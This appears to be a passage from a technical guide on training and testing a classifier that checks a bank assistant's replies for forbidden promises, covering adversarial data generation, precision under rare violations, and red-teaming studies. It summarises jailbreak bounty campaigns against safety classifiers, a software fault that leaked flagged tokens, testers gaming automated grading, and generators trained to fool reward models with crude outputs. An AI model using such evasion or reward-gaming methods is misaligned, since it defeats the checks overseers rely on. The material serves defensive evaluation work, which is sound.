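A builder can also discard generated texts that look too unlike real ones. Ilin and colleagues tried this on their classifier of user prompts, before the adversarial training described earlier. They used a small safety model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. They kept the generated prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to those of real validation prompts with the same label. They describe comparing each prompt with the average real embedding, but their formula uses the closest real example.

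| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 generated prompts, unfiltered | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 1 million generated prompts, unfiltered | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Generated prompts that passed the filter | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The researchers compare the filtered set with the full million prompts, which gives gains of 0.22 in F1 and 0.23 in AUPR. But the unfiltered set of 100,000 also does better than the million, and the filter's gains over that smaller set are 0.18 and 0.12. The researchers don't report how many prompts passed the filter, and a random selection of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

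The validation set may have inflated the result too. The filter chose training data that resembled labelled ToxicChat prompts, and the researchers then tested the classifier on ToxicChat. *ToxicChat* (2023) drew its roughly 10,000 user messages from a single chatbot demo over two weeks, and four researchers labelled them. Even with separate validation and test prompts, part of the gain could come from matching that demo's users and those labellers' judgements, and that part might not carry over to another product.

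Overlap between the validation and test sets would be more serious. The published dataset has a training set and a test set but no validation set, and Ilin and colleagues don't explain where their validation prompts came from. If they came from the test set, the filter selected training examples for their similarity to the test data. A bank should use separate real texts for filtering, for choosing the final version of its verifier, and for testing.

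It is also unclear whether the filter removed artefacts. The embeddings came from a safety model, so they probably represent harmfulness as well as style. A harmless prompt mislabelled as unsafe would differ from the real unsafe prompts, and the filter might discard it for that reason. Some of the improvement could therefore come from cleaner labels.

In adversarial training, the filter may also discard the kind of example the generator is supposed to find. If the bank's known violations are all in prose, for instance, the filter may reject a promise hidden in a table of projected balances as too unusual. The bank could instead compare the style of generated texts in both classes with that of its assistant's ordinary replies, which are plentiful. It would need an embedding that captures style and largely ignores content; otherwise the filter would favour compliant texts.

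## Measuring the finished verifier and the gain over simpler methods

By the end of adversarial training, the bank has plenty of scores, but most come from texts its own generator wrote. These scores can't show how well the verifier will handle the assistant's real responses, or whether a simpler method would have worked as well. To answer both questions, the bank needs test data from outside the training process.

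### Test data that can support a claim

The bank should set aside two collections before training begins. One is a random sample of the assistant's ordinary responses, used to measure false alarms. The other contains violations that people wrote or the assistant produced, used to measure misses. The generator must never receive these texts, even as seed examples, and the bank should use them only for the final test.

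Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to judge whether a problem in English had been correctly translated into formal logic. They separated training and test problems by identifier, but then found that 298 of the 950 test cases repeated the text of a training problem under a new identifier. Removing the repeats lowered the verifier's AUROC only slightly, from 0.961 to 0.955. A bank should still check for overlap by comparing the texts themselves, including the customers' messages.

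A perfect score on a small test is also weaker evidence than it looks. A verifier that catches all 100 violations in a test could still have a true miss rate of 3%.

After training, people should try to get new violations past the verifier. The AI developer Anthropic did this on a large scale for a pair of classifiers, one reading users' messages and the other reading the model's responses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 405 invited participants could earn up to $15,000 for a method that reliably got forbidden information past both. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts.

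That result applies to a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later built a much more practical version but tested it on recorded and automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours are weaker evidence about that version. The bank's testers should attack the exact verifier the bank plans to deploy, at the threshold it will use.

They should also attack the whole system, because one apparent success against the prototype came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response. The strongest participants mostly exploited the automated grading of their results, so the bank needs people to confirm each claimed violation. Comparing campaigns of different sizes requires a common unit, such as the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses.

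### Why the training generator's success rate proves little

Suppose the share of the generator's confirmed violations that the verifier misses falls from 40% to 5% over three rounds. The verifier may have improved, or the generator may now produce a narrower range of violations. If 90% of its violations are now promises in tables and the rest are promises in prose, a verifier that catches all of the first kind but only half of the second still misses just 5% overall. The verifier could also have learned to recognize the generator's style, or started to flag almost everything about investments.

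Old attacks can fail against a new model even if it is no more robust. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained generators to fool three leading reward models, which score responses to prompts. Texts that fooled one model seldom fooled another. Retraining the bank's verifier might likewise replace its weaknesses with new ones that the old generator does not target.

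A better automated test is to freeze the finished verifier and train a new generator against it, preferably one from a different developer. Bukharin and colleagues did part of this by retraining their attack after each round, and they stopped when it no longer succeeded. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of text that this attack method can find.

### What rare violations do to precision

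Suppose one in every 1,000 of the assistant's responses breaks the rule, and the verifier catches 95% of violations and flags 1% of compliant responses. In 100,000 responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 compliant responses, so its precision would be 95/1,094, or 8.7%. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, its precision would be 99%.

In general, if π is the share of responses that are violations, r is the share of violations caught and f is the share of compliant responses flagged,

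$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When π is small, f matters far more than r.

| Verifier | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 1% of compliant responses | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Catches 100%, flags 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Catches 95%, flags 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Catches 95%, flags 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Catches 95%, flags 0.05% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

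The low rates in the last rows are achievable in some products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on production traffic for a system that reads each response together with its conversation.

The base rate also changes what a score means. If the bank trains on equal numbers of violating and compliant texts, a well-calibrated score of 0.5 means even odds of a violation in the training data, but only about a 0.1% chance in real traffic. The score has to reach 0.999 before a violation in real traffic is as likely as not. But if a missed promise costs the bank 100 times as much as a needless block, the bank should block when the real odds of a violation exceed 1 to 100, or a score of about 0.91.

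Costs like these are hard to estimate, so a builder can cap false alarms instead. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below limits on three collections of harmless prompts. The limits were a rise of 0.5 percentage points on longer real conversations, a 5% rate on single questions, and a rise of 5 percentage points on a benchmark for excessive refusals.

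An average false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the false alarms are concentrated on one topic. If 5% of the assistant's responses concern investments and all 999 false alarms are among them, the verifier blocks about a fifth of the bank's answers about investments. Anthropic saw a milder version of this with its later classifiers for chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

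This is another reason to train on many compliant near misses like those *HaloGuard 1.0* describes. Sharma and colleagues expanded their list of permitted topics to reduce the prototype's refusals. They also changed the thresholds and data augmentation, so the improvement can't be credited to the list alone.

A second check can also remove false alarms. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a lightweight classifier that reads the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. This adds about 1% more computation. Suppose the bank sends its 1,094 flagged responses to a slower model that confirms 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about 90 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, and precision rises to 64%.

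The bank can measure the verifier's false alarms on real traffic by running it on 100,000 logged responses and having people label the 1,094 it flags. Measuring misses this way would take much more labeling. The five missed violations are somewhere among the 98,906 unflagged responses, so a person would have to read about 20,000 to find one. The bank therefore needs a separate collection of violations to measure misses.

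### Redwood Research's study of injurious stories

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most careful early measurement of adversarial training for an output classifier. They used four sets of texts to train a classifier to detect stories in which someone is injured.

| Source of training texts | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories selected to contain more injuries than usual | 166,210 | 10% |
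| Contractors' own attempts | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of those attempts | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors' rewrites with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The contractors submitted only texts they believed were injurious, but labellers agreed with them on fewer than half of their unaided attempts. Human labels were therefore essential, and the disputed texts could still serve as compliant examples.

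The researchers added the adversarial sets one at a time and retrained the classifier after each. Each time, they removed an equal number of ordinary stories, so all four classifiers trained on 166,210 texts. A later classifier therefore could not have done better only because it had more data.

On ordinary stories, the classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injurious texts, and adversarial training made no measurable difference. Two misses in a sample this size are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test couldn't have detected even a large improvement. Precision was also low here. The final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless texts, so only about 9% of the texts it rejected were injurious.

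In the attacks, though, contractors working without the tool took 2.2 times as long to fool the final classifier as the first one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Later classifiers also caught more of the texts that had fooled earlier ones. Most texts that fooled the final classifier would also have fooled its predecessors, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had failed to remove.

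The researchers could still beat the final classifier by using different strategies from the contractors, and the texts they found had more direct injuries. The contractors' examples tended to be borderline, and labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test texts, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Training had made the classifier more robust to attacks like those it had trained on, but had not eliminated its failures. A bank would therefore benefit from employing some testers who haven't seen the earlier attacks.

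### Whether the contest earns its cost

Suppose adversarial training raises the share of human-written violations that the bank's verifier catches from 70% to 85%. The bank can't yet attribute the gain to training the two models against each other, because the verifier also trained on more examples, which the training loop had selected and checked. As a control, the bank needs a second verifier trained on the same number of label-checked examples, produced by the same generator before its adversarial training. A third verifier would separate the effect of selecting examples from the effect of training the generator.

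| Extra training data for each verifier | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| 5,000 confirmed texts from the untrained generator, chosen at random | |
| 5,000 confirmed texts from the untrained generator that the verifier got wrong | The benefit of selecting hard examples |
| 5,000 confirmed texts from the trained generator that the verifier got wrong | The benefit of training the generator |

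All three sets should have the same mix of labels and topics. The bank should also repeat each training run with several random seeds. When Singh and colleagues added artificial errors to their training data, AUROC improved by only 0.005 in a single run but by an average of 0.022 over three seeds. The single-run gain was smaller because the original verifier's first run had been unusually good.

The main benefit of training the generator may be that it finds hard examples with fewer generated texts. If 10% of the untrained generator's confirmed non-compliant texts fool the verifier, collecting 5,000 that do takes 50,000 confirmed texts. If training raises the rate to 30%, it takes about 17,000. Adversarial training is then worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than generating and checking the other 33,000 texts, or if the trained generator finds violations that the untrained one never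 would.

Adversarial training can require a lot of extra compute. Bukharin and colleagues put the overhead of their method at about three times ordinary training, but their baseline includes training an assistant with the finished reward model. Training the reward model alone would take 32 GPU-hours without adversarial training and 480 with two rounds of it, or 15 times as much.

No published study appears to have run the full control. The closest comparisons each lack something.

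| Study | What its verifier reads | Closest comparison | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILLGuard | Chinese prompts or responses (the generator writes only prompts) | Rewrites by an untrained generator | A described label check on the rewrites |
| DuoGuard | Prompts or responses (the generator writes only prompts) | All generated texts against selected ones | An untrained generator |
| Apple's classifier | User prompts | The generator before and after adversarial training | Equal amounts of data, and a label check in the loop |
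| APRM | Steps of mathematical reasoning | Training without its stabilising methods | An untrained generator |
| Ziegler and colleagues | A story excerpt and its next sentence | Ordinary stories, with equal total data | A language model as the generator |
| Bukharin and colleagues | A prompt and its response | Randomly mismatched responses | Equal amounts of data, and an untrained generator |

BARRED, by contrast, shows how well label-checked examples from an untrained generator can work, but doesn't compare them with examples from a trained one. CHILLGuard's results are the most informative for someone building a verifier. In those results, more than half of the gain came from the untrained generator.

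### Mutating correct texts by rule

A program can also create violations by editing correct texts, which avoids training a generator. Singh and colleagues did this to translations into formal logic, making changes such as reversing a comparison, altering a number, or swapping the two sides of an implication. These changes can be hard to notice because the altered version may still run normally.

The logic solver Z3 then checked each mutation against the original in both directions. The researchers kept a mutation only if it ran, gave the same overall verdict as the original and had a different logical meaning. They added 732 of these mutations to 2,591 translations by a language model. The test set contained only translations by language models, so the gain of 0.022 in average AUROC can't come from recognising patterns specific to the mutation program.

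In a further test on six collections in unfamiliar logical styles, the verifier's average AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.85. These results are less convincing because the same kind of mutation produced the errors in the tests. The comparison was also uneven, since the improved verifier had more data, more training and a more even balance of classes.

Training on mutations seems to have made the verifier rely more on the problem. When the researchers withheld the English text, the original verifier reached an AUROC of 0.859 from the translation alone. After training on mutations, the AUROC fell to 0.781. With the wrong problem attached, it was 0.532, close to chance. So the verifier was comparing the two texts, though it could still detect some errors from the translation's form.

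For the bank, a program could change "may have your deposit" to "will have your deposit", or delete a warning about losses. These edits take little compute and keep the assistant's style. But no solver can confirm that the result is a promise, so the edited examples need the same label check as generated violations. A program also can't produce a promise hidden in a table of balances unless someone has already thought of that kind of violation.

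### Generating examples from the policy without a contest

Anthropic's classifiers show what a builder can achieve with prompted models. Sharma and colleagues began with a list of permitted and restricted topics, which they call a constitution. They had a language model without safety training write queries on every topic, then write harmful and harmless responses to each query. A second prompted model removed refusals.

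The developers varied the results by translating and paraphrasing them, and added harmless texts from contractors. They also gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and prompted it to write new attacks. They didn't train any of these generators on the classifiers' mistakes, but they did adapt the classifiers when they noticed weaknesses, so people did some of the work that an adversarial generator would otherwise do.

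In automated tests, the later version of the guarded system blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Performance improved with more training data and generally with more kinds of variation, so a builder whose verifier is still improving with prompted data can generate more of it instead of training a generator against the verifier. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare their data with an adversarial generator's, and few companies could match the scale of their work. In its abstract, *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't attribute the successor system's progress to a trained adversarial generator either.

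### Using disagreement between two models

Bukharin and colleagues keep the contest but replace the label check with a second reward model. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the other. The generator's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

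T(x) is the average score of an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, and C is large enough that the second case always gives a lower reward. The reward therefore favors responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low. λ, set between 8 and 12, gives the second model's low score the most weight. In an ablation, the attack never succeeded without the threshold T, and its success rate fell from 93% to 16% with equal weights.

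Ziegler and colleagues tried a related idea in 2022, rewarding a language model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Often they disagreed because one classifier had raised a false alarm, and the model also kept producing similar examples. Bukharin and colleagues reduce the first problem by rewarding disagreement in only one direction.

Disagreement between the two models is still an imperfect check on labels. In a simulation with a known measure of quality, greater disagreement correlated strongly with lower quality for the generator's unusual responses (−0.70), but barely at all for ordinary responses (−0.05). The method also misses a bad response if both models overrate it.

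Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on the three leading reward models. Many successful attacks were crude, such as responses that repeated the prompt, lacked punctuation or contained gibberish. After training on these attacks, a reward model could guide an assistant's training for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. That helps when another model is being trained to get high scores, but a bank's assistant isn't optimized to fool its verifier and seldom writes gibberish.

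The bank could adapt the method by adding a stronger second model that reads the full policy. It would then reward texts that the verifier passes but the second model confidently calls violations. The bank should keep the dataset small at first, because Bukharin and colleagues got the best results from about 1,000 adversarial examples. Using more made performance worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

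### When to use the contest, stop it or collect real data

The bank should start with prompted examples that cover its policy, add edited pairs and check all the labels. Adversarial training is worth trying if the resulting verifier still misses violations that people wrote, more prompted examples have stopped helping, and the untrained generator rarely produces a violation that the verifier misses. The bank also needs a label check that people have tested on disputed texts. If that check is unreliable, the bank should improve it first, because adversarial training would mostly find texts that the check mislabels.

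A one-round pilot, run alongside the equal-budget control, is enough to show whether to continue. The bank should stop if the contest's advantage is no larger than the variation between random seeds. Later rounds should end when the catch rate on human-written validation examples stops rising, when false alarms on real traffic increase, or when most of the newly selected texts are mislabeled. Bukharin and colleagues saw little gain after two rounds, so two is a sensible default limit.

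If false alarms are the main problem, real data is the better choice. In the base-rate example, one person could review the 1,094 flagged responses in about 18 hours, at a minute each. The review would give the bank 999 compliant near misses in its assistant's own style and 95 real violations. Finding that many violations by random sampling would take about 95,000 responses. The bank should also collect new responses when the policy changes or when the four-cell test shows that the verifier is judging texts by their source.

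Flagged responses are less useful for reducing misses, because the verifier has already caught every violation among them. The bank can find some missed violations by reviewing responses that score just below the threshold and by following up on customer complaints. These methods will rarely find violations that score far below the threshold and lead to no complaint, so the bank still needs people or a generator to invent examples of those.
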